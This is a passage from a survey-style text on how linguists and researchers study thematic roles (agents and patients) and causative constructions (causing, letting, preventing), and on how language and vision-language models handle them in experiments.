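To separate these explanations, researchers could train the same model on outcomes alone, on movement alone and on both, with manner and result verbs matched for frequency. They would also need to show each verb with the same range of objects and settings, so that the model could not recognize sweeping just from the presence of a broom. If the account is right, manner verbs should gain more from movement and result verbs more from outcomes. BridgeV2 contains both kinds of evidence, but two verbs dominate it, leaving too few examples of the others for a fair test.

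## Who did what to whom

When a fox chases a rabbit, both animals run, but they play different parts in the event, called thematic roles. The fox is the agent, the participant that acts, and the rabbit is the patient, the participant acted on. A model can recognise the fox, the rabbit and the chasing but still swap the two roles.

### Agents and patients by degrees

Linguists have often tried to list a fixed set of roles, such as agent, patient, instrument and experiencer (the participant that perceives or feels something). The list has to be short enough to support general rules, such as "the agent is the subject", and long enough to give every participant of every verb a role. Levin (2019), in *On Dowty's 'Thematic Proto-roles and Argument Selection'*, explains why the linguist David Dowty gave up on such lists in 1991. Someone who sees a bird need not do anything on purpose or change anything,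 so seeing seems to need a role other than agent. A runner who crosses a finishing line moves but does not affect the line, so crossing seems to need yet another role. Each new role makes the rules less general, and the boundaries between roles remain unclear.

Dowty replaced the list with two clusters of properties, the proto-agent and the proto-patient:

| Proto-agent | Proto-patient |
|---|---|
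| Takes part deliberately | Changes state |
| Is sentient or perceives something | Measures the event's progress, as a lawn does for mowing |
| Causes an event or a change in another participant | Undergoes the effect of another participant |
| Moves relative to another participant | Stays still relative to another participant |
| Exists independently of the event | Does not exist independently of the event |

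A property counts only if it follows from the verb's meaning in every context. A participant can have all the properties in a cluster, some of them or none. An assassin has all the proto-agent properties and is a clear agent. Someone who sees a bird is sentient but doesn't have to act deliberately or cause anything, and so is a less clear agent. The verb "need" gives its object only the last proto-patient property, since people can need a house that nobody has built yet.

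Dowty used the clusters to predict that, in an active sentence with a subject and an object, the participant with more proto-agent properties will be the subject and the one with more proto-patient properties will be the object.

"Fear" and "frighten" are a good test of Dowty's rule, because "Mary fears thunder" and "Thunder frightens Mary" can describe the same lasting attitude. Mary is sentient and the thunder causes the feeling, so each has one proto-agent property, not counting existence. When the counts are about equal, the rule allows either participant to be the subject, and English has a verb for each choice. "Frighten" can also describe a sudden scare, in which Mary goes from calm to afraid. Undergoing a change is a proto-patient property, so Mary should be the object, as in "The bang frightened Mary".

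The tie depends on treating the thunder as a cause in both sentences. That is debatable for "fear", because Mary can fear a flood that never happens. If "fear" doesn't make its object a cause, Mary has more proto-agent properties and the rule correctly makes her the subject, but then the two verbs differ in meaning after all. The rule also gives every property equal weight. Levin reports that later linguists thought this was wrong, because a participant that causes the event is always the subject, regardless of how many proto-agent properties each participant has.

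The clusters seem to match how people understand sentences. In *Thematic role properties of subjects and objects* (Kako, 2006), people rated subjects as more agent-like than objects, and objects as more patient-like than subjects. They did this even with nonsense sentences such as "The rom mecked the zarg", so grammar alone gives people some information about roles. When other researchers labelled the properties across a large collection of text, a few combinations were common but the vast majority appeared only a few times, so a short list of roles would have hidden most of the variety.

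According to Levin, verbs that describe an agent changing a patient by acting on it, such as "break", take a subject and an object in every language. Verbs for touching a surface do so less consistently, and verbs of perception and emotion less consistently still. Gentner's claim that languages group the elements of events differently should therefore hold better for verbs like "fear" than for verbs like "break". Most experiments on models use verbs such as "punch" and "save", which make it clear who acts on whom.

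### The same words in different roles

To recognise that a sentence mentions a fox, a model needs only the word "fox". To represent the chase, it also has to bind each animal to a role. Suppose a model simply added up the embeddings of the words, with $e_f$ for the fox, $e_c$ for the chasing and $e_r$ for the rabbit. Because addition ignores order,

$$e_f+e_c+e_r=e_r+e_c+e_f$$

and "the fox chased the rabbit" would have the same embedding as "the rabbit chased the fox". One remedy is to transform each participant's embedding according to its role, with a matrix $A$ for agents and another, $P$, for patients. If $s$ is the embedding of the original sentence and $s'$ that of the reversed one, then

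$$s-s'=(Ae_f+e_c+Pe_r)-(Ae_r+e_c+Pe_f)=(A-P)(e_f-e_r)$$

The two sentences now differ, but only slightly if either the role transformations or the participants are similar. Real language models receive information about word order and can combine words in more complicated ways, so they could represent roles. Experiments can test whether training them to predict words makes them do so.

### Lawyers who save authors

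Denning and colleagues designed their first experiment to set roles against grammar. They wrote 94 base sentences in which either participant could plausibly be the agent, such as "The lawyer saved the author", and made four variants of each:

| Variant | Roles | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| The attorney rescued the writer | Same | Same |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | Same | Different |
| The author saved the lawyer | Reversed | Same |
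| The attorney was rescued by the writer | Reversed | Different |

Denning and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each variant and its base sentence in BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 and Persimmon, which range from 110 million to 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights). In all four models, the role-reversed sentence was closer to the original than the passive paraphrase was. They estimate that this holds for 95 to 100 per cent of such sentences in BERT and 77 to 91 per cent in Llama 2.

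People showed the opposite pattern. The researchers analysed similarity ratings from 117 students, who each rated only one pair of each kind, mixed with unrelated pairs so that they wouldn't notice the study's purpose. The students rated the passive paraphrase as much more similar to the original than the reversed sentence. They rated the paraphrase about as similar to the original as the version with synonyms, and the reversed sentence about as dissimilar as the version that changed everything.

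Vocabulary may partly explain the models' result. The reversed sentence has the same words as the original, while the paraphrase adds "was" and "by". The models were evidently sensitive to word choice, since even the reversed sentence was closer to the original than "The attorney rescued the writer" was.

A more basic objection, which also arose with easy and hard features, is that a model can represent roles reliably even if they hardly affect overall similarity. Suppose an embedding had just three numbers: 10 for the words, 2 or −2 for active or passive, and 1 or −1 for who is the agent. The original sentence would be (10, 2, 1), the reversed one (10, 2, −1) and the paraphrase (10, −2, 1). The reversed sentence would have a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the original and the paraphrase 0.92, the same pattern as in the experiment. Yet a classifier that used only the third number would identify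 the agent every time.

### Looking for roles inside the models

The second experiment addressed this objection with classifiers. If the sentences had been only active and passive, a classifier could have relied on the order of the nouns and the word "by". Denning and colleagues therefore used 12 structures, including "The man gave the woman the milk", "It was the milk that the man gave to the woman" and "The woman was given the milk by the man". Each structure had a second version with the man and the woman swapped. With 50 sets of nouns and verbs, this made 1,200 sentences.

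The classifier had to decide whether two sentences assigned the same roles. It was trained on 10 of the 12 structures and tested on the other two, for each of the 66 possible pairs. When it used the models' hidden units (the numbers that make up the internal representation of a sentence), its accuracy was mostly below 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best layer, in GPT-2, averaged about 63 per cent, but its accuracy on individual pairs of structures ranged from 32 to 99.5 per cent.

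These low scores are hard to interpret because the classifier was linear and received the difference between two representations. If one number in each representation were 1 when the man is the agent and −1 when the woman is, the difference would be 0 for matching pairs and 2 or −2 for opposite pairs, and no single cut-off separates 0 from both. Unless the sentences in each pair came in a consistent order, a classifier using that number alone could get at most three pairs in four right, even though the number recorded the roles perfectly. Some scores were above that limit, so it did not apply throughout, but a simpler test would classify each participant's role separately.

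BERT's attention heads gave much better results. An attention head determines how much the processing of each word draws on each of the other words. A classifier reached 79 per cent using only the best head's ten weights between the verb and the participants in a sentence. In this head, the verb drew more on the agent than on the patient in most of the structures, wherever the two nouns stood. It was the best of 144 heads, but several others also scored well.

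Denning and colleagues compare these figures with 70 per cent for people, but that is the share of participants who rated pairs with matching roles as more similar, not how often people get the roles right when asked.

The attention result shows that BERT extracts roles, but not that it uses them to predict words. The researchers tested attention heads only in BERT, because in the other three models each word can draw only on itself and on earlier words. All four models date from 2023 or earlier. Denning and colleagues excluded models with further training on human feedback because they wanted to know what word prediction achieves by itself.

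#### Models trained from scratch

In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four small models on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They then gave the models sentences with questions about one role at a time, such as "Who took a walk?" Each model had to mark the words in the sentence that answered the question. The score is the overlap between the marked words and the correct ones, with 100 for a perfect match.

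They compared an untrained network, a trained network with its internal layers frozen, and a trained network in which every weight could adapt to the questions. In the first two, only the final classifier and the input word embeddings could change.

| Parameters, excluding embeddings | 0.4 million | 3.2 million | 18.9 million | 56.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 24.2 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 26.1 |
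| Trained layers, frozen | 36.4 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| All weights adapted | 44.6 | 53.3 | 63.8 | 65.8 |

To express how much of the ability came from learning to predict words, they calculated

$$E=\frac{F_{\text{frozen}}-F_{\text{untrained}}}{F_{\text{adapted}}-F_{\text{untrained}}}$$

Word prediction accounts for 47% of the largest model's improvement over an untrained network (18.6 divided by 39.7) and 60% of the smallest model's. The share falls with size because larger models gain more from adapting to the questions.

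This estimate is too high because changing the embeddings can help the frozen layers with the new task. The embeddings cannot by themselves distinguish a dog that bit a child from a child that bit a dog, though, because a word's input embedding is the same wherever the word appears. When Griffiths and Musolesi fixed every embedding except that of the marker between question and sentence, the advantage of trained over untrained layers shrank to 3.6 points in the largest model and 2.7 in the next largest, and disappeared in the two smallest. This is evidence that models learn something about roles from predicting words, though much less than the first figures suggest.

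The sentences are also easier than those Denning and colleagues used. In "The dog took a long walk in the park", only the dog could have taken the walk, so a model can find the agent without using the grammar. A better test would ask the same questions about reversible sentences.

#### Removing the agent neurons

Griffiths and Musolesi also looked for neurons whose activity varied with the role of the answer. For each role, they set the weights of these neurons to zero, trained the model on the questions and measured its score for that role. Without its agent neurons, the smallest model lost 2.9 points on agents and the next smallest lost 1.9, but the two larger models gained 1.9 and 14.4 points. Removing the time neurons lowered the score for times at every size, by 2.4 to 4.9 points, while removing the neurons for location or manner never lowered the score for that role.

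Griffiths and Musolesi removed agent neurons from existing models, without retraining them afterward, and repeated the test five times. Agent scores fell by 9.4 points in the smaller GPT-2 model and 0.8 in the larger one. In the Pythia family, the change went from −8.3 points at 70 million parameters to +0.5 at 410 million, which is indistinguishable from zero. Removing random neurons had almost no effect in either family. Griffiths and Musolesi suggest that agent neurons interfere with the task in larger models, but each of these figures comes from a single training run, and the scores were very low to begin with, at 9.6 for agents in the largest model.

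The replications therefore support a weaker conclusion, that larger models depend less on a handful of agent neurons. They do not confirm that removing these neurons helps. The larger models may spread the information more widely, though the evidence is mixed. In the smallest model, about 2 of the 4 attention and other layers account for 80 per cent of the effect on agents, compared with 21 of 48 in the larger GPT-2, which is more layers but a smaller share of the total.

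### Asking the models directly

The simplest test is to ask a model who did what. Denning and colleagues avoided this partly because a correct answer might come from a memorised template. Unusual sentences reduce that risk. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) gave people and 31 language models sentences such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat" and asked whom the student liked. Plausibility doesn't help here, because a student could like either the man or the teacher.

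GPT-5 correctly answered 98 per cent of the questions about these doubly nested sentences and all the questions about sentences such as "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain", where a reader may confuse the two people. People scored 32 and 37 per cent, but the comparison is unfair to them. They saw one word at a time for less than half a second each, could not look back, and had five seconds to answer, and a failure to answer counted as a mistake. Model size also mattered. Llama's 90-billion-parameter model scored 88 and 93 per cent on the two kinds of sentence, and Gemma's one-billion-parameter model scored 44 and 41.

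GPT-5 did much worse on sentences that readers tend to misread at first. After "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", it was asked whether the man hunted the deer. The expected answer is no, because the deer is grammatically only the subject of "ran". GPT-5 gave that answer 32 per cent of the time when set to reason briefly and 87 per cent when set to reason at length. Some of the answers counted as wrong are reasonable, though, since a man hunting near a deer may well be hunting that deer.

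So the strongest models of 2025 could assign roles in both simple reversible sentences and much harder ones. This is compatible with the similarity results.

#### A verb that nobody has heard before

Models might still learn roles verb by verb instead of learning how English marks them in general. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, Wilson and Frank (2026) tested this with an invented verb, "blorked". People completed active sentences by dragging nouns into the blanks, and feedback taught them that white things blork red things. They then placed the nouns in passive sentences, such as "The … has always been blorked by the …", where the red thing comes first. The researchers chose white and red things because no English verb seems to select its subjects and objects by colour, so participants could not rely on the meaning of a familiar verb.

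People did about as well on passive sentences as on active ones. Language models trained on the active sentences did far worse on the passives. This was true even when buildings blorked vehicles, which is similar to what "shelter" and "house" describe. The models succeeded on passives only when people blorked drinks, the subject and object that English speakers expect with "drink" and "sip".

This is good evidence that the tested models tie roles to familiar verbs more than people do. But the largest model had only 2.8 billion parameters, and further training on a few active sentences may have taught the models only that white things come first. A large model that was given the same sentences in its prompt, rather than trained on them, might do better.

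### Role swaps in pictures

A caption can name everything in a picture and still reverse the roles. Early tests checked whether image-text models could detect this error by giving them captions with the same words in different orders. The best-known of these tests is Winoground, a set of 400 examples from 2022. CLIP scored only slightly above chance when it was first tested on Winoground, according to *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026). Other early tests replaced the verb to check whether models recognized the action itself.

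In a newer test, CLIP's scores depended little on roles. Ling, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing vs. Believing*, generated 400 pictures of unlikely events, such as a rabbit chasing a tiger and a bear cub bottle-feeding a zookeeper. The average cosine similarity between picture and caption was 0.295 both for correct captions and for captions with the roles swapped. CLIP represents each caption as a single embedding, which here apparently contained little more about the event than an unordered list of the caption's words would.

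Newer systems generate answers instead of comparing two embeddings. When Ling and colleagues asked which of two descriptions fitted each picture, people were right 95 per cent of the time. Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 89 per cent, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 86 and GPT-5.4 scored 81. Openly available models that answered without reasoning first scored between 33 and 48 per cent. Guessing would score about 50 per cent, so 33 per cent is worse than chance, although Ling and colleagues describe these results as chance level. These models often chose the description of a more usual event, such as a tiger chasing a rabbit, over the one that matched the picture.

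One of these models, Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters, often represented the roles correctly but did not use them in its answer. It chose the right description only 38 per cent of the time. When it first wrote its own description of the picture and a stronger language model used that to choose between the options, accuracy rose to 76 per cent.

These pictures test whether a model relies on what usually happens, as well as whether it can identify who did what to whom. The correct description was also always the unusual one, so a model could get a perfect score by choosing the stranger sentence without using the picture.

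#### Red shirts and blue shirts

*ROLECUE* (Abtahi and Maksud, 2026) avoided both problems by using 192 generated pictures of a person in red and a person in blue, either of whom could be pushing, carrying or feeding the other. The sentences were in six languages, because languages mark roles differently. English relies on word order and the passive, whereas a Japanese speaker can mention the patient first and mark the roles with small words after the nouns. A model that always assumes the first person mentioned is the agent will misinterpret sentences that mention the patient first.

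The researchers asked each model who was acting in the picture, who was acting according to the sentence, and whether the two matched. Guessing would give 50 per cent on each question. The table shows some of the worst results, all for sentences that mention the patient first.

| Model | Language | Picture alone | Sentence alone | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | Japanese | 99.4% | 100% | 54.5% |
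| Qwen3-VL-8B | Turkish | 99.0% | 100% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | German | 99.4% | 36.4% | 18.8% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | German | 100% | 15.6% | 6.8% |

MiniCPM evidently took the first person mentioned to be the agent. Combined with a correct reading of the picture, this leads to the wrong answer almost every time. InternVL identified the agent in both the picture and the sentence but seldom rejected a sentence that didn't match, answering "yes" 95 per cent of the time. When Abtahi and Maksud required stronger evidence for a "yes", using a threshold set on other actions, InternVL's accuracy rose to 88 per cent, so much of its failure came from a bias towards answering "yes". Telling models to identify both agents before answering did not reliably help, and often made them worse.

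Larger models in the same families had little trouble. Qwen3-VL-32B was nearly perfect in all six languages, and InternVL3.5-38B scored at least 90 per cent on every set of patient-first sentences. Three versions of GPT-5.6 also generally scored well, though their scores varied by language. Exchanging the roles of two people in a clear picture is therefore no longer a problem for the best systems, but it still causes errors in smaller ones.

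Chasing was the hardest of the 12 actions to judge from the picture alone. InternVL3.5-8B named the right person in only one of the 16 pictures of a chase, and two other models did so in nine. A still picture shows two people running but not whether one is gaining on the other. Even so, InternVL3.5-38B and Gemma 4 identified the chaser in all 16, so a still picture can be enough.

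## Causing, letting and preventing

A fox can make a rabbit run, a gap in the fence can let it escape, and a closed gate can prevent it from escaping. The rabbit does much the same thing in the first two cases, but "make" implies that it might have stayed put without the fox, while "let" implies that it was already trying to get out. To choose between these verbs, a person or a model needs some idea of what would have happened otherwise.

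### A word, an affix or a phrase

A causative is a verb or construction saying that someone or something, the causer, made an event happen. The participant that the causer affects is the causee. Levshina (2018), in *Finding the best fit for direct and indirect causation*, describes the three main types:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Single verb | English *kill* |
| Verb with an affix | Turkish *öl-dür-* "kill", from *öl-* "die" |
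| Phrase | English *cause to die* |

The boundaries between the types are not sharp. French speakers say *j'ai fait courir Paul* for "I made Paul run", and hardly anything can come between *fait* and *courir*, so they behave almost like a single verb.

English has few causative affixes, such as the *-en* in "widen", but they are common in other languages. Song surveyed 310 languages in *Nonperiphrastic Causative Constructions* and found that 278 form causatives by changing the verb itself, usually with an affix. In Japanese, for example, *ik-* means "go" and *ik-ase-ta* means "made (someone) go".

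### Why "kill" is shorter than "cause to die"

Suppose John shoots Bill in the forest on Monday and Bill dies at home on Tuesday. It is odd to say that John killed Bill at home on Tuesday, but fine to say that John caused Bill to die there. "Kill" suggests direct causation, in which the causer acts on the causee without an intermediary and the cause and the result happen together, while "cause to die" allows for a gap between the cause and the result.

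Many languages show the same tendency. Speakers of Nivkh, in the Russian Far East, add the suffix *-u* to "be dry" to say that someone dried bread to make crusts. With the longer suffix *-gu*, the sentence can mean that someone let the bread dry out by not covering it.

The linguist John Haiman explained this by iconicity, a resemblance between form and meaning. The more linguistic material separates the cause from the result in a sentence, the further apart the two events seem. He noted that "I caused the chicken to die" suggests no physical contact, as if the speaker had magical powers.

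Haspelmath (2008), in *Frequency vs. iconicity in explaining grammatical asymmetries*, argues instead that people talk about direct causation more often. He argues that languages tend to have short forms for whatever people say often, because hearers can predict it. In a large corpus of British English, "kill" occurred 2,400 times with a pronoun as its object, and "cause to die" twice. Haspelmath concedes that this comparison is problematic, since people might say "kill" more often just because it is shorter.

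Languages with two causative affixes offer a better test. In Amharic, *a-bälla* means "feed" and *as-bälla* means "force to eat". Both prefixes attach directly to the verb, so Haiman's distance is the same. The prefix for indirect causation, *as-*, is longer, as Haspelmath's account predicts. But the shorter prefix also combines with fewer verbs, so Amharic also fits a third account, in which direct causation is expressed by forms that combine with only a limited set of verbs.

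To compare these accounts, Levshina collected 74 pairs of causatives from 46 languages, each from a different family. Directness was associated more consistently with length than with distance, grammatical independence or range of use, which favours Haspelmath's account. But Levshina selected languages whose grammars already described such a contrast, so the study can't be used to estimate how many languages have it.

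In Russian, *lomat'* means to break something, while the longer *lomat'-sja* describes something breaking, with no causer mentioned. Such pairs are hard for iconicity to explain, because if more complex events had longer names, *lomat'* should be the longer verb. *Coding causal noncausal verb alternations* uses corpus data from seven languages to argue that frequency predicts which verb in such a pair gets the extra marking.

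#### Aliens and cacti

In real languages, direct causation is usually also the more frequent kind, so it is hard to tell whether directness or frequency matters. Levshina (2019), in *Linguistic Frankenstein, or How to test universal constraints without real languages*, separated the two with an invented language. Participants watched flying saucers make cactus-like plants grow, shrink, appear or disappear. In three quarters of the clips the saucer flashed a yellow light from above, and in the rest it flashed a blue light from the left. Both kinds of causation were equally direct. Each kind of flash had its own causative prefix, which came in a short and a long version (*te-* and *tere-*, for instance). Participants saw both versions equally often, then described eight clips themselves.

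| | Frequent kind of flash | Rare kind of flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short prefix | 168 (61%) | 137 (49%) |
| Long prefix | 109 (39%) | 140 (51%) |

The 70 participants used the short version more often for the frequent kind of flash, so frequency can produce the pattern without iconicity. Levshina calls the bias very strong because it appeared after a single round of learning. The difference of 11 percentage points is modest, though a small preference could reshape a language over many generations. The experiment also doesn't rule out iconicity, because its design gave iconicity no way to affect the choice. The evidence favours frequency as the main explanation.

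### What counts as direct in thirteen languages

The project Causality Across Languages tested directness with film clips instead of grammar books. *Causatives cluster semantically by juncture level across languages* (Bellingham, Bohnemeyer and colleagues, 2023) used 43 short clips of everyday causes and effects. The causer acted on purpose, acted by accident, or was a natural force such as wind. The causee acted deliberately, reacted to a fright or a push, or was an object. The clips also varied in whether anyone came between the cause and the result. In one, a man knocks over a tower of cups, and in another, a woman startles a man, who then knocks the cups over.

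Speakers of each language first described the clips. The researchers then combined each construction with as many clips as they could, and at least 12 speakers per language rated how well the resulting sentences fitted the clips. The languages were Chuvash, English, Ewe, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Russian, Sidaama, Spanish, Swedish, Urdu, Yucatec Maya and Zauzou.

A computer sorted the 60 constructions into three groups using only the ratings, with no information about grammar. The groups correspond roughly to single verbs, phrases such as "make someone go", and separate clauses such as those with "because". Affixes that combine with any verb were grouped with the phrases. This is good evidence that causatives of similar form have similar meanings across unrelated languages.

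The languages agreed less about what makes causation direct. Bohnemeyer's *Using statistical classification to discover cross-linguistic semantic prototypes* reports that in most of them, the absence of an intermediary best predicted whether speakers accepted a single verb. Yucatec speakers, for example, use one verb for the man who scatters the cups, but need a longer construction with "made" for the woman who startles him. For most longer constructions, intention and control mattered more. Zauzou speakers gave the phrasal causative top ratings 97 per cent of the time when one person deliberately got another to act, but only 58 per cent when a natural force affected something that did not act deliberately.

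*Modeling causative complexity across languages with the Interclausal Relations Hierarchy* (Bellingham, Järnefelt and colleagues, 2019) reports preliminary results in which Japanese and Korean differed most from the other languages. Japanese speakers accepted a short causative even when there was an intermediary, but not when the causer was the wind or a person who had acted by accident. In Korean, the characteristics of the affected participant mattered most. For more than half of the clips, most speakers of these two languages accepted only descriptions with separate clauses, while very few speakers of Yucatec or Zauzou required separate clauses for any clip.

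So speakers of different languages prefer short forms when causation is direct, but the languages differ in how much intention and intermediaries matter. This gives some support to Gentner's claim that languages group the elements of events in different ways. The role of intermediaries is not fully settled, because an earlier round of the project, which used an eight-point rating scale, found no significant effect.

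### Forces as arrows

Talmy's theory of force dynamics distinguishes causing from letting and preventing, which directness does not do. In this theory, one participant in an event tends towards motion or rest, a second opposes that tendency, and the stronger one determines the outcome. Wind causes a resting log to move by overcoming its tendency to stay put. Someone who opens a gate lets a rabbit run by removing an obstacle to its own tendency to run.

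The psychologist Phillip Wolff turned this into a theory based on three questions: whether the patient tends towards the outcome, whether the other force opposes that tendency, and whether the outcome happens.

Take a toy boat with a motor, and a buoy to the east. Forces towards the buoy are positive and forces away from it are negative. The net force is the sum of the two:

| | Motor | Wind | Net force | Does the boat reach the buoy? |
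|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | −2 | +5 | +3 | Yes |
| Enable | +2 | +3 | +5 | Yes |
| Prevent | +2 | −5 | −3 | No |

In the first row, the boat is heading away from the buoy and the wind drives it back, so the wind causes the boat to reach the buoy. In the second, the wind pushes the boat in the direction it is already going. In the third, the wind overcomes the motor.

The boat in the second row would still have arrived without the wind, but later, so "help" is a better description than "enable". "Enable" fits better if a current also pushes the boat away with a force of −3. Without the wind, the net force is then 2 − 3 = −1, and the boat drifts away. A wind of +2 raises the net force to +1, and the boat arrives.

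Forces can also act at an angle to each other. In Wolff's theory, the boat tends towards the buoy only if its motor points that way. Suppose the buoy is due east, the motor pushes north-east, written (2, 2), and the wind pushes south-east, (2, −2). Their sum is (4, 0), which takes the boat due east to the buoy. The theory predicts "cause" because the motor did not point towards the buoy and the wind did not push in the motor's direction, but the boat still arrived.

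Letting requires one more step. If a rope holds the boat back, the motor's +2 and the rope's −2 add up to zero. When Ann unties the rope, the net force becomes +2 and the boat leaves. Ann has let the boat go without pushing it. Wolff treats this as double prevention, since Ann prevents the rope from preventing the boat's departure.

Wolff tested the theory with animations in which fans blew on a boat, and people's choices among "cause", "help" and "prevent" largely followed its predictions. The theory is harder to apply when Ann persuades Bo to leave, because nobody can measure the force of an argument. It also leaves out intention, so a deliberate push and an accidental one can have the same arrows even though Japanese speakers may describe them differently.

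A machine that learns from video may struggle to tell the first two rows of the table apart, because the boat reaches the buoy in both. If a clip starts after the wind has begun to act on the boat, it may not show whether the wind caused the boat to reach the buoy or helped it get there, unless the viewer can tell which way the motor was pushing.

### Testing whether a language model knows the difference

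Differences in frequency make it harder to test whether a language model distinguishes direct from indirect causation. "Killed him" is over a thousand times as common in English text as "caused him to die", so a model trained on that text will assign it a far higher probability whatever happened. A fair test would therefore keep the two sentences fixed and change the story. If the model distinguishes the two kinds of causation, its preference for "killed" should weaken when the man is shot in the forest on Monday and dies at home on Tuesday.

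The ratings from Causality Across Languages would be a good benchmark. Researchers could give a model written descriptions of the clips and compare its ratings of the same sentences with the speakers' ratings. A model that applied English usage to Japanese would accept short causatives for accidents, which Japanese speakers reject. To test whether a model distinguishes causing from enabling, researchers could reverse the motor in a written version of the boat problem. The correct verb should change even if the boat still reaches the buoy.

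#### "Ann frightened Bo because she …"

People usually complete "Gary scared Anna because" with a reason about Gary, and "Gary feared Anna because" with a reason about Anna. Psychologists call this bias implicit causality.

*Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) gave such openings to ChatGPT and to Vicuna, an openly available model, and recorded how often the next pronoun referred to the object, Anna:

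| | After verbs like "scare" | After verbs like "fear" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0% | 95% |
| Vicuna | 1% | 89% |

Both models have the same bias as people and show it almost every time. But a model can do this after learning only which participant each verb presents as the source of the feeling, since the reason usually concerns that person. A harder test would begin with a story in which Gary fears everyone and Anna is perfectly gentle, so that Gary's fear is more likely to be explained by something about Gary than by something about Anna.

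A model can also choose the expected pronoun but give a reason that doesn't make sense. *Implicit causality in GPT-2* (2022), which reproduced earlier work on this bias in a much older model, therefore had people judge the quality of the continuations as well.

People differ in how they assign responsibility. In *The role of intentionality in causal attribution is culturally mediated*, Evers, Bellingham and colleagues showed speakers of Mandarin, Spanish and Yucatec Maya videos of two actors in a causal chain. Participants divided ten tokens according to who was responsible for the result, and the weight they gave to intention varied by population. A model that matches English speakers may therefore not match people in general.

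### Breaking the vase and laughing the baby

English speakers can say "the vase broke" or "Ann broke the vase". The verb has the same form in both, but the second sentence adds a causer. Linguists call this the causative alternation. *Blackbird Language Matrices* (2026), a set of language puzzles for models, includes two groups of verbs that allow it, change-of-state verbs such as "open" and manner-of-motion verbs such as "roll". "Laugh" doesn't allow it, so adults say "the clown made the baby laugh", not "the clown laughed the baby".

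Children do say such things and later stop, although adults seldom correct them systematically. There are two main explanations. According to the first, called preemption, a child who keeps hearing "made her laugh" where "laughed her" would have expressed the same meaning concludes that "laughed her" is wrong. According to the second, called entrenchment, every use of "laugh", including "she laughed", strengthens the familiar patterns and weakens the unfamiliar one. Every sentence that contributes to preemption also contributes to entrenchment, so their effects are hard to separate in children.

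In *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) separated the two by controlling the models' training data. They trained small models from scratch on 26 million words of conversation between children and carers, with each verb reduced to its basic form. They then tested "go", "laugh", "cry", "sleep", "sneeze" and "smile" with 100 sentence pairs per verb, such as "Tommy laugh Mary" and "Tommy make Mary laugh". None of the test sentences occurred in the training text.

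Models trained on the full text assigned a higher probability to the "make" version for all six verbs. They assigned it a lower probability than the alternative for verbs such as "hit" and "push", which normally take an object, and the results for "break" and "roll" fell in between. Even a small model can therefore learn from conversation alone which verbs alternate.

#### Removing the evidence

To find out how the models learned this, Wang and colleagues trained two new sets of models for each verb. For the first set, they removed every sentence that used the verb in a construction like "made me laugh". For the second, they removed the same number of sentences with other uses of the verb. If the models learned through preemption, the first set should have assigned "Tommy laugh Mary" a higher probability, because the evidence against it was gone. For most of the verbs, the first set assigned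 it a lower probability.

The models seem to have treated "made her laugh" as evidence *for* "laughed her". They may have learned from verbs like "boil" that the two patterns go together, since people both boil water and get water to boil. In a second analysis, Wang and colleagues compared the models just before and just after a training batch that contained a sentence like "made me laugh". The probabilities of the two test sentences generally rose or fell together, whereas preemption predicts that one should rise as the other falls. Shared words could explain part of this link, because training on "laugh" can make both sentences more probable.

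Removing all 7,452 such sentences, for every verb, had a weak effect in the direction that preemption predicts. Wang and colleagues suggest that evidence from many verbs together may restrain a learner when evidence about one verb does not.

The results for single verbs are based on few sentences. In a corpus of about five million utterances, "smile" appeared with "make" or a similar verb only 15 times, and "laugh" did so 99 times. Removing 15 sentences is unlikely to change much. The models also had only text, so they had no information about whether a clown was present when someone said "she laughed". Preemption depends on noticing that a speaker chose one description of an event over another, and a learner that could see the events might do this better.

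The choice of measure also matters. An earlier study by Guo and colleagues measured how strongly models preferred the correct sentence to the incorrect one. Suppose a model's average surprisal is 6 bits per word for "Tommy laugh Mary" and 3 for "Tommy make Mary laugh". If removing sentences with "make" from the training data raises the second figure to 4, the gap shrinks from 3 bits to 2, even though the surprisal of the incorrect sentence has not changed. The smaller gap could be misread as greater tolerance of the error, so Wang and colleagues measured the incorrect sentence alone.

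All six verbs are real and common, so the experiment tests whether models avoid an unfamiliar use of a familiar verb, not whether they extend the alternation to a new verb. A researcher could test the latter by teaching a model an invented verb in sentences like "the vase dacked" and then measuring the probability of "Ann dacked the vase". The earlier experiment with "blorked" suggests that small models might do poorly on this test, although it used passives rather than causatives.

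### Causes in a scene

None of these experiments requires a model to work out what caused an event. A language model can learn from text that vases break when people drop them, and that "because" often comes before a reason, without being able to tell from a video whether Ann dropped the vase or it slipped off the shelf by itself.

Some early work on video tried to recover the forces directly. *Grounding the Lexical Semantics of Verbs in Visual Perception using Force Dynamics* describes Siskind's 1992 argument that the meanings of simple verbs of movement depend more on changes in force relations than on the pattern of motion. When someone picks up a cup, for example, the cup's path can vary a great deal, but its support has to shift from the table to the hand. Most other systems of the time classified real video by motion alone, so they could confuse a hand lifting a cup with a hand rising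 beside a cup being raised by a string.

Current video models learn from far more data, but they still receive only pixels, so they have to infer contact, support and resistance. *Action Without Interaction* (2026) tests whether models can find the moments of contact and release, and separately whether they can name actions and objects. The naming tests include GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Separate tests are useful because a model that names the action correctly but cannot find when the hand takes hold may have relied on the objects, as with the knife and the loaf.

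Detecting contact would still not be enough to distinguish all three of Wolff's verbs. A hand on a child's back may be pushing a reluctant child towards the water or steadying one who wants to go in. A test could separate causing from enabling using pairs of videos that show the same contact and the same ending but differ in how the child behaves beforehand. A model that chose the same verb for both videos would be relying on the outcome.

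## How events unfold and where they end

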